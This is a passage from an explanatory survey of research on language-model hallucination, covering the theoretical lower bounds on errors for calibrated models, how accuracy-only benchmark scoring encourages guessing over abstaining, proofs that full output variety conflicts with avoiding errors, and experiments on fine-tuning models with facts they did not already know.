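Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that replies are alike partly because the people whose preferences developers use to train assistants tend to favour familiar text. Training therefore pushes a model towards the most typical answer. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers together, with a probability for each, and report that this increases variety without reducing factual accuracy.

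Verbalized Sampling may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model to list all the answers it could. On a set of simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with the plain request when allowed up to 100 answers, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

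A list probably works because the model can avoid repeating its earlier answers, so it can give a different answer each time without choosing unlikely words. This stops working in the Dahl example, where a model that listed its titles in order of probability would get two right and then give *The Time Machine*, which Dahl did not write.

### When variety costs accuracy

Text can be more varied without containing more fabrication. Lee and colleagues' smallest model, with 126 million parameters, and their largest, with 530 billion, both scored 0.90 for variety under nucleus sampling. By their measure, the smallest got 63.7% of its names wrong and the largest 33.3%. The largest model made fewer errors with random sampling than the 1.3-billion-parameter model did with greedy decoding.

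For any one model, though, choosing words more randomly has usually produced more unsupported content, as it did in both *Neural Path Hunter* and Lee and colleagues' tests. How much harm this does depends on what is chosen at random. A model can safely pick at random which of Dahl's books to mention, but not whom to name as their author.

Variety in human replies can also mislead. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2023) compared five human replies to each of 9,192 conversations, using a score that rises when replies contradict one another. Questions drew the most varied replies, averaging 5.72, while promises and other commitments drew the least varied, averaging 4.29. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, found almost no difference. Asked "Are you free tonight?", one writer replied that they were busy and another that they were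 free at eight. Both replies are good, and each could be true of its writer. A scheduling assistant that picked between them at random would match the variety of the human replies but would often be wrong about whether its user was free.

Reducing randomness helps only if the model's most likely word is correct. Even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, Lee and colleagues' largest model misidentified the novelist whose book was adapted into the film *The Best of Me*, naming another American who writes similar books.

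## Facts that appear once in the training text

If a user types only "write a short biography of" and a name, the model has to supply the birthplace, degree and employer from what it learned in training. Nearly every claim is therefore extrinsic, and the user mainly cares whether the biography is true.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a model makes false statements, which they call hallucinations, about facts that appear once in the training text. The limit holds even if the training text contains no errors.

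Kalai and Vempala use the term *factoid* for a plausible piece of information that may be true or false, with no general rule to determine which. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a program writes such sentences unprompted, nearly all of them will be false, because few of the possible combinations of person, food, place and day ever happened.

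### Estimating what the training text left out

The proof requires an estimate of how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing's method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this from the text itself.

Suppose 1,000 documents each give one person's birthday. Of the people covered, 200 appear in only one document each. The other 800 documents cover 160 better-known people, with five documents each. The *Good–Turing estimate* is that the next document has a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance of giving a birthday missing from the collection.

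This is because a document removed at random can stand in for the next one. Its fact is missing from the remaining 999 only if it appeared once, which is true of 200 documents in 1,000. The estimate counts documents rather than people. Of the 360 people in the collection, 56% appear once, but they account for only 20% of the mentions.

Kalai and Vempala define calibration by the meaning of text rather than its individual words. When a calibrated model gives each factoid in a set the same probability, that probability matches the factoids' average frequency in real text. Birthdays missing from the training text make up about 20% of what people will write, so a calibrated model has to assign them at least about 20% of its probability. The training text gives no way to distinguish the true dates from the false ones, and each unseen person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so nearly all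 of that 20% goes to false dates.

A model that only repeated its 1,000 training documents would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to facts that make up 20% of real text.

The formal result, with at least 99% probability, is

$$h \ge m - c - 300\,r - \frac{6.2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of generated factoids that are false, and $m$ is the *monofact rate*, the share of training observations whose fact appears exactly once. $c$ is the model's miscalibration, which ranges from 0 to 1, $r$ is an upper bound on the number of true factoids per false one, and $n$ is the number of documents.

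With 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.196, which cancels almost the whole 20%. It falls to 0.006 with a million documents and the same monofact rate, so the formula gives a useful guarantee in this example only if the collection is large. The formula also guarantees nothing for birthdays, however many documents there are, because there is one true date for every 364 false ones, which makes $300r$ equal to 0.82. It works better for factoids with many parts, such as lunches, where false combinations far outnumber true ones.

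### What the proof assumes

The proof describes an idealized world:

- Each document contains at most one factoid. Kalai and Vempala say this only simplifies the notation.
- Every factoid in the training text is true, and the documents are independent draws from a world that does not change. Real training text contains errors, which would probably raise the rate.
- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones.
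- After training, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, and none is expected to be more common than another. Kalai and Vempala consider this the most important assumption. People who eat the same lunch every day violate it, because a model can learn the habit. A weaker form of the result allows some unevenness.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

The limit doesn't apply to many facts. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers such as 572 and 120,523, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong. Facts that recur often, such as Einstein's birthday, add nothing to the monofact rate. The limit also doesn't apply when a source supplies the fact, as in Wizard of Wikipedia, because a program could check its reply against the source.

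Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though most real references should appear many times in the training text. Authors list their papers on their websites and CVs, and several indexes repeat them. Kalai and Vempala accept that their limit does not explain invented references, and suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

### Recognising valid statements

A year later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of all kinds. They compared generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In this hypothetical test, half the statements are valid and come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random.

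Any language model can take the test. If there are $E$ possible errors, count the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above $1/E$. Then

$$e \ge 2k - \frac{V}{E} - d,$$

where $e$ is the share of generated statements that are errors, $k$ is the share of test statements the model misjudges, and $V$ is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap, $d$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training distribution.

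The factor of 2 comes from comparing weights. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2E)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/E$. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects also have half the weight in the test that they have in real text. A calibrated model must put as much total probability on rejected statements as real text does. At most $V/E$ of that probability can be on valid statements, so the rest must be on errors.

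If 20% of valid statements are birthdays that the model has not seen and therefore rejects, they make up 10% of the test, because half of the test's statements are valid. Doubling this 10% gives the original 20%.

Models can also fail the test for reasons other than missing facts. They process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

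Kalai and colleagues also proved a version for arbitrary facts that includes prompts and "I don't know" replies. For birthdays, it reduces the deduction from 82 points to about half a point. Its allowance for chance is larger, at 12 points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. If 20 million examples out of 100 million were one-off birthdays, a perfectly calibrated model would have to give a false date at least 18% of the time. They also describe a calibrated model whose rate would be at most about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

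Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the limit. A calibrated model would learn to give that reply about as often as people do, but the fact that one writer does not know a birthday does not indicate whether the birthday appears elsewhere in the training text.

### Experiments with repeated facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact recurred. They began with very simple models that predict each item only from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why a hallucination rate of 50% doesn't violate the limit.

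They then created 10,000 fictional biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. They trained two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2 on these biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns changed calibration while keeping the monofact rate at about 28%, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last third of training. This cut hallucinations by roughly 40% in the smallest T5 model, while its accuracy in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about level. With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving, but hallucinations remained more common.

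In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. In T5, early repetition made no lasting difference. These results are consistent with the proofs, because miscalibration lowers the *minimum* error rate without guaranteeing that the actual rate will fall. A model can be miscalibrated by favouring facts it knows well or by favouring false statements.

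The 40% cut may also have a drawback that the experiment did not measure. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model more confident about the repeated facts, and they warn that it may then generate those facts too often. A model that recited a few hundred biographies would have a low hallucination rate but little breadth, which none of their four measures captures. The experiments support a link between facts that appear once and errors, but they are weaker evidence that repetition is a good remedy.

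### Models that abstain

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion that hallucination is unavoidable, although their paper's title suggests it. The limit applies to calibrated models, and calibration is a goal of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can give up calibration in later stages.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a model that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know", but it predicts human text very poorly. In practice, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training that was partly meant to reduce hallucination. This is consistent with the theory, though the proofs use a different kind of calibration.

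Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' continued guessing to the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess at a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

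They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $q$ of being right then expects

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same team, compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%. In a further test, the team instructed both models always to guess. GPT-5-mini then scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first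 test came from declining to answer.

The team also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered each question twice, then abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores before and after this change.

| Model | Accuracy only | 1-point penalty, not stated | 1-point penalty, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
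| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

If accuracy is the only score, a developer who adopts the method drops in the rankings. With a penalty for wrong answers, the method helps all four models whether or not the question states the penalty, so the penalty alone seems to fix the developer's incentive. Stating the penalty also lets a model adjust how often it answers. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero without the consistency check, so it would have done better by never answering.

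The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would reward, but not whether training under such a rule would produce a model that abstains when it should.

### Replies to the incentive argument

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested stated thresholds on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, though the rate was already so high that it had little room to rise. Without the line, the rate had plenty of room to rise, but the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. Abstention in these models therefore depended mostly on whether the prompt offered it as an option, and little on the threshold.

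Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, but this helped only partly, because the model's decisions did not consistently follow thresholds absent from that training. These models are small, and the four larger ones did respond to the stakes. Still, a high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model's decision to abstain depends on how likely it is to be right.

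Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination is built into the transformer, the standard design for language models. They say a transformer always produces a next word and has no internal representation of what it knows, so it cannot tell when to abstain. On this view, only an outside system that checks claims against a store of facts can prevent hallucination.

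This objection is partly mistaken, because Kalai and colleagues do not attribute hallucination to scoring alone. Half of their paper is about pretraining. OpenAI also writes in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

GPT-5-mini's results also fit badly with the claim that models cannot tell when to abstain. About 22% of its answers were right when it had to guess, compared with about 43% of the answers it chose to give when it could decline. It therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. This reduces errors even if it is what Ackermann and Emanuilov would call a learned pattern of words. They have a stronger case that it will not remove every error, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini chose to give were still wrong.

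*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination and that scoring practices add more. Kalai and colleagues' proofs, however, support a guaranteed minimum only for calibrated models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate the two experimentally. If an assistant invents a birthday, their analysis can't show how much each cause contributed.

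### Abstaining in a biography, an essay or a story

All these tests use questions with short answers, where a model can decline to answer. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the whole text as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural.

Suppose a model is writing a biography and could include ten details, with a 99% chance of being right about each of seven and a 60% chance for each of the other three. If the chances are independent, a biography with all ten details is free of errors only 20% of the time. Leaving out the three doubtful details raises that to 93%. The model then abstains on three claims but still writes the biography the user asked for. It could also be vaguer, such as by giving the season of birth instead of the date, or ask which person of that name the user means.

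The biography becomes shorter or vaguer as a result, and graders may not reward that trade-off. WildBench, the one benchmark of the ten that might give some credit for admitting ignorance, uses real user requests and a 10-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 points both to answers with hallucinations and to answers that lack key information. A reply of "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user. Studies of long answers have measured how accuracy changes when models say less.

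An essay gives a model more freedom, because the user usually hasn't asked for any particular fact. A model writing about courage can choose a well-documented example over an obscure one. It can also state an opinion, which doesn't require recalling a fact such as a birth date. If every model did this, though, essays would lose breadth, because they would keep using the same famous people as examples. Other proofs deal with how far a model can avoid errors without that loss.

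Abstaining on doubtful facts makes little sense in a story. The keeper of an invented lighthouse has no true name, so a rule that allowed only claims with a 75% chance of being true would forbid naming the keeper. Kalai and colleagues exempt fiction in a brief aside, and their division of statements into valid ones and errors would have to be redefined for it. Spreading probability over many names that never appeared together in the training text causes errors in a biography but gives a story the variety the user wants. A historical novel may invent a soldier's letters home and still need the right year for the battle. If no year is probable enough, the model could leave it out without spoiling the story.

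## Proofs that full variety conflicts with avoiding errors

Since 2024, computer scientists have studied whether any learning method could eventually produce every valid text and no invalid ones. The limit based on facts that appear once does not answer this question, because it applies only to calibrated models.

### A game with valid examples only

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reduces the problem to a game. A *language* here is an infinite set of strings, such as all true English sentences. The learner, a program, has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the target and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every string in the target. After each example, the learner must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some point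 on, every string it produces belongs to the target. It gets no feedback, so it may never have a way to determine that it has reached that point.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every *countable* list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., even if the list never ends. The result was surprising because earlier work by E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that, for most interesting infinite lists, no method can win a harder version of the game, in which the learner has to *identify* the target by settling on the right entry in the list.

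As Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, the method builds a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before. After enough examples, the target joins the chain and stays there. The learner can't tell which candidate is the target, but the last one lies inside all the others, so its strings belong to the target. As more examples arrive, the last candidate may keep shrinking, so the learner draws on an ever smaller part of the target. This loss of breadth resembles *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

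### One missing number

An example adapted from *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) shows the difficulty. The valid strings are either all the positive integers or all of them except one. The learner does not know whether a number is missing and, if so, which one. Suppose the adversary has shown every number from 1 to 10 except 7. The learner cannot tell whether 7 is invalid or just has not been shown yet.

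A cautious rule is to name a number larger than any shown so far, such as 11. This may produce errors at first, but not after the adversary has shown a number larger than the missing one. However, the learner will now never name 7, even if 7 is valid, or any other number the adversary has skipped.

A less cautious rule is to pick at random from all the numbers not yet shown. This leaves out no valid number, but if 7 is invalid, the learner may keep naming it forever. It may also name 7 more often as it sees more examples. Suppose it gives 1 a weight of 1/2, 2 a weight of 1/4, 3 a weight of 1/8 and so on, and chooses among the unseen numbers in proportion to their weights. After seeing every number from 1 to 10 except 7, it names 7 with a probability of 89%. After seeing every number from 1 to 20 except 7, the probability is 99.99%.

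A compromise is to allow every unseen number except the smallest, which is roughly what Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method does here. If 7 is missing, the learner eventually excludes only 7, which is correct. If no number is missing, the learner makes no errors but always excludes one valid number, because once 7 appears it excludes the next smallest unseen number instead.

No learner can close that last gap. Suppose the adversary withholds 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this continued for ever, 1 would be invalid, so a perfect learner must eventually rule it out. As soon as it does, the adversary shows 1 and withholds the next number it has not yet shown, and repeats this each time the learner rules out the withheld number. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are valid, yet the learner keeps ruling out valid numbers. If the learner instead refuses to rule out a withheld number,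 the adversary can withhold it for ever, and the learner never rules out an invalid number.

### Why full coverage would reveal the target

Kalavasis and colleagues extended this conflict from single examples to a general theorem. In their main version, the examples are random draws from the target, not an adversary's choices. Let $K$ be the target, $S_n$ the first $n$ examples, and $\operatorname{supp}(G_n)$ the set of strings to which the trained model gives a probability above zero. The learner has breadth if, as $n$ grows,

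$$\Pr[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1.$$

A learner has *full variety* if the chance that its model can produce every unseen valid string approaches 100%. It is *consistent* if the chance that the model can produce anything else approaches zero. A learner with both properties must end up with a model whose possible outputs are exactly the unseen valid strings.

The theorem is that if a list of candidates is not identifiable, no learner can have both breadth and consistency for every target on it. The proof requires that some procedure can decide whether the trained model could ever produce a given string. Models that write word by word meet this condition, because one can feed them the string piece by piece and check whether each next piece has a probability above zero. On lists that are not identifiable, a learner can still achieve consistency without breadth, and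 its chance of failure then falls exponentially with the number of examples.

The proof is by contradiction, and it is easiest to follow in the game with an adversary. Suppose a learner had both properties. After enough examples, its possible outputs and the examples together would make up exactly the target. An observer could then identify the target as follows:

1. Put all possible strings in a fixed order.
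2. After $n$ examples, check which of the first $n$ strings are either examples or possible outputs of the model.
3. Guess the first candidate on the list that agrees with all $n$ results.

Every wrong candidate differs from the target on at least one string, so the checks rule it out when they reach that string. The guesses therefore settle on the target, which is impossible if the list is not identifiable. The version with random draws also requires a proof that randomness does not make these lists identifiable.

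Angluin found that a list is identifiable exactly when each language in it has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings such that no other candidate containing them fits strictly inside the language. In the missing-number example, the set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of numbers, some candidate contains them all and lacks a different number. If the learner knew that any missing number was 100 or below, the numbers 1 to 100 would be a tell-tale, and full breadth would be possible.

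Charikar and Pabbaraju then found a list for which no learner can have both properties, whether or not it meets the condition about checking outputs. Later in 2024, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, without that condition, that a learner can have full breadth without errors on a countable list if and only if the list is identifiable. Their proof generalises the adversary's strategy of withholding a string until the learner rules it out.

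### Weaker kinds of breadth

Having to be able to produce every valid string is an extreme demand, so both teams also studied weaker ones. Several of these depend on a looser form of Angluin's condition, which allows another candidate to fit inside the language if it lacks only finitely many of the language's strings. The missing-number example meets this looser condition because each smaller candidate lacks just one number.

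| What the learner must achieve | Lists that allow it | Missing-number example |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, no omissions | Identifiable | Impossible |
| No errors, finitely many omissions | Looser condition | Possible: allow any number above the largest shown |
| The same, with a set of possible outputs that eventually stops changing | Identifiable | Impossible |
| Finitely many wrong strings, no omissions | Looser condition | Possible: allow any unseen number |
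| Examples and outputs together cover the target, with finitely many wrong strings | Looser condition | Possible: name 1, 2, 3 and so on in order |
| Possible outputs closer to the target than to any other candidate | Identifiable | Impossible |
| Unlimited wrong strings, no omissions | Every countable list | Possible: allow every number |

The definitions that allow finitely many wrong strings count each wrong string once, however often the learner produces it. The bold rule therefore passes the fourth test with just one wrong string, even if it names 7 nearly every time. Naming the numbers in order is a better solution, because the learner names the missing number only once. Charikar and Pabbaraju use this solution, which works because strings the learner has already produced count under their definition, *exhaustive generation*.

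The requirement that the outputs stop changing is meant to reflect real training, which eventually produces a finished model. The cautious rule fails this requirement because the learner must raise its lower limit every time a larger number appears. A learner that always allows all positive integers would meet the requirement, but it could make one error.

For some lists, the learner fails even if it may omit finitely many valid strings. In another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples, the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown point upwards. If the smallest number shown so far is −5, then −6 may or may not be valid. Stopping at −5 might leave out infinitely many valid numbers, and going down without limit might add infinitely many invalid ones. Kalavasis and colleagues note that the looser condition also cannot be met for the regular languages, a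 class of simple formal languages far less complex than any human language.

Examples of invalid strings can make identification possible. Gold showed that if the learner eventually sees every possible string labeled valid or invalid, it can identify the target on any countable list by guessing the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. In the missing-number example, the learner can allow every unseen number until one is labeled invalid, then exclude that number.

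Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which can supply information that valid text lacks. But the theorem assumes that every invalid string eventually gets a label, and people can label only a tiny fraction of the false statements a model might make. One label is enough in the missing-number example, whereas each person's birthday has 364 wrong answers. In practice, feedback has not guaranteed variety either, since current assistants often give much the same answer each time.

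### Learners that never stop making errors

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game requires the learner to stop making errors eventually, which no current language model does. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue for ever and limit how often they happen. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to $t$ at which the learner fails to produce a valid unseen string, its *hallucination rate* is at most $\beta$ when

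$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \le \beta.$$

So the share of wrong steps may rise above $\beta$ for a while, but not by any fixed amount in the long run.

Their first result is that a learner allowed to make infinitely many errors can succeed where one limited to finitely many can't, even if its error rate must fall to zero. In their example, the target consists of all the strings along an endless path that forks in two at every stop. The first stop holds one string, the second two, the third three and so on. Once the adversary shows one string from a stop, the learner can safely name the others there. When all of them have been shown, the learner has to guess which way the path turns, and the adversary can always choose the other way. The errors therefore never end, but they become rarer. A learner that plays well makes at most 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps (2%) and at most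 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2%).

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee is that a learner never needs to make infinitely many errors when the collection is countable. It does not cover this collection because the infinite paths are uncountable, meaning they cannot all be put in a numbered list.

Panigrahi and colleagues then proved that the possible rates form a *strict hierarchy*. For any rate above zero, there is a collection of languages that a learner can generate at that rate but no lower. Some collection allows a rate of 30%, for example, but not 29.9%. In the worst case, the learner is never right. This happens if the target can be any infinite set of positive integers, because the adversary can always choose a next number larger than every number either side has named.

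A learner could lower its error rate by repeating valid strings. If it output one valid string 90 times and ten different invalid strings once each, its error rate would be 10%, although ten of its 11 different strings were invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also considered learners that are not allowed to repeat strings, and proved that the hierarchy still holds.

### Whether more errors bring more breadth

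Panigrahi and colleagues relate errors to breadth by measuring breadth as *density*, the share of the target's first $n$ strings, in a fixed order, that the learner ever produces as $n$ grows. No method can guarantee a density above one half, because the adversary may show half of the strings first, and the learner gets no credit for repeating them. They report that Kleinberg and Wei have found a method that guarantees one half for every countable list while making only finitely many errors.

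In the missing-number example, the learner only needs to name the smallest number that neither side has named. Since each side names one number per turn, the learner names at least half of the numbers, and it names the missing number at most once. The density result is more hopeful than the breadth theorem because density counts everything the learner produces over the whole game, while the theorem concerns what the learner could produce at a single moment.

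More errors therefore can't improve the guarantee for countable lists. For larger collections, Panigrahi and colleagues proved a second hierarchy. For any hallucination rate above zero and any density up to one half, they can construct a collection that allows exactly that combination. For such a collection, no learner can achieve a lower rate, even by giving up all breadth, or a higher density, even by making errors at every opportunity.

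A simpler collection shows why making more errors may not increase breadth. It contains every set of positive integers that includes all the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8 and so on). A learner that names only powers of 2 is always right, but they may be a vanishing share of the target. If it tries any other number that the adversary has not shown, the adversary can leave that number out of the target, so each such guess adds an error and no breadth.

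In July 2026, Panigrahi and colleagues left open whether there are also collections for which a higher hallucination rate allows a higher density. If such collections exist, the proofs do not yet show how much breadth a given increase in errors would bring.

### What applies to real models

The theorems assume nothing about a model's size or design. Their most transferable point is that valid examples alone can't always show whether a text missing from them is invalid or merely rare. A larger model trained on the same examples would face the same ambiguity.

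But the breadth theorem only rules out a method that works for every target on a list. A method may still work perfectly for some of them. In the missing-number example, the bold rule makes no errors if no number is missing. Likewise, a particular model could have both breadth and consistency in the actual world, though its developers could not have known this in advance from valid examples alone.

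The theorem's definitions also ignore how likely each output is. A standard language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so under unrestricted sampling it has full breadth and counts as inconsistent, however rarely it makes an error. Cut-offs such as nucleus sampling set some probabilities to zero, but they can remove valid strings along with invalid ones. Users care more about how often errors occur. The breadth theorem does not quantify this, but the limit based on single occurrences does, under narrower assumptions.

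The results also describe what happens with unlimited examples and computing time. "Eventually" could mean after more text than people will ever write, so a real model may make many errors even where success is guaranteed in theory. The impossibility results require infinitely many valid strings, but a real model has a maximum output length and therefore finitely many possible outputs. Like Kalai and Vempala's proof, the theory usually assumes that every example is valid.

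Few users need anything close to full breadth. Nobody would notice if a model could not write one particular good essay. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT models on artificial grammars, and Kalavasis and colleagues mention these experiments as an encouraging sign that models can be both fairly accurate and fairly varied.

The theorems also do not show that varied fiction requires errors. For fiction, the target would be the set of acceptable stories, so an invented lighthouse keeper would not count as an error.

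## Fine-tuning assistants on answers they do not know

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers therefore usually add *supervised fine-tuning*, which is maximum-likelihood training on requests paired with good answers, often written by people. Suppose the training data pairs the question "Where is Benedict?" with the correct answer, "Hubbard County". A model that did not learn this in pretraining can't work it out from the question. Training still raises the probability of "Hubbard County", and may also teach the model to answer such questions confidently whether or not it has learned the answers.

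Fine-tuning a model on answers it does not know creates a new form of the mismatch between source and target. The target contains facts missing from what the model learned earlier, much as the target in a divergent summary contains facts missing from the article. Checking the answers for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because they can all be true. The same answer may also be harmless for one model but unfamiliar to another.

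### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether such answers cause hallucination. They first measured what a model already knew by asking it short questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been fine-tuned. They asked each question in ten prompts with different sample questions. For each prompt, they collected the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question.

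| Class | How the model answered | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers sometimes right | What does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
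| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size, each with a different share of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts. The training sets did not contain the test answers, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. A fall in accuracy therefore meant that it had become worse at using what it already knew.

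The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all the facts, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Removing the unknown facts before training barely changed peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline. The harm came from learning the unknown facts, so stopping early avoided most of it.

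Training only on unknown facts did more damage. Accuracy peaked at 37.5% and fell to 25.8% after 50 passes. On highly known facts, which the model had answered correctly every time before this training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, even though the training answers were true.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear formula, where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set:

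$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U.$$

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For seven kinds of question absent from training, the effects were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore lead a model to make errors about who founded a company.

A model trained on "maybe known" facts reached 43.6% accuracy, while one trained only on highly known facts, which seem like the safest training data, reached 40.5%. The difference came mainly from better performance on other "maybe known" facts.

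In a further test, the researchers replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell by about a sixth, from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, while wrong answers fell by more than half, from 57.0% to 22.4%.

The experiment tested only one model, on answers of a few words, and few developers would train for 50 passes over the training data. Gekhman and colleagues left long answers and ordinary mixtures of tasks to later work.

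### Guessing and forgetting

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of what a model produces when it lacks the answer. During fine-tuning, the model cannot easily learn each unfamiliar answer separately, but it can lower its loss by matching how common each answer is across the unfamiliar examples. They call this a "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it for unfamiliar questions.

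They tested this with multiple-choice questions on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another they were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained on the second set split its answers between B and C, but it answered familiar questions normally.

The same thing happened with trivia. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model learned to give that reply mostly to unfamiliar questions. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, regardless of what the model knew, it gave that reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

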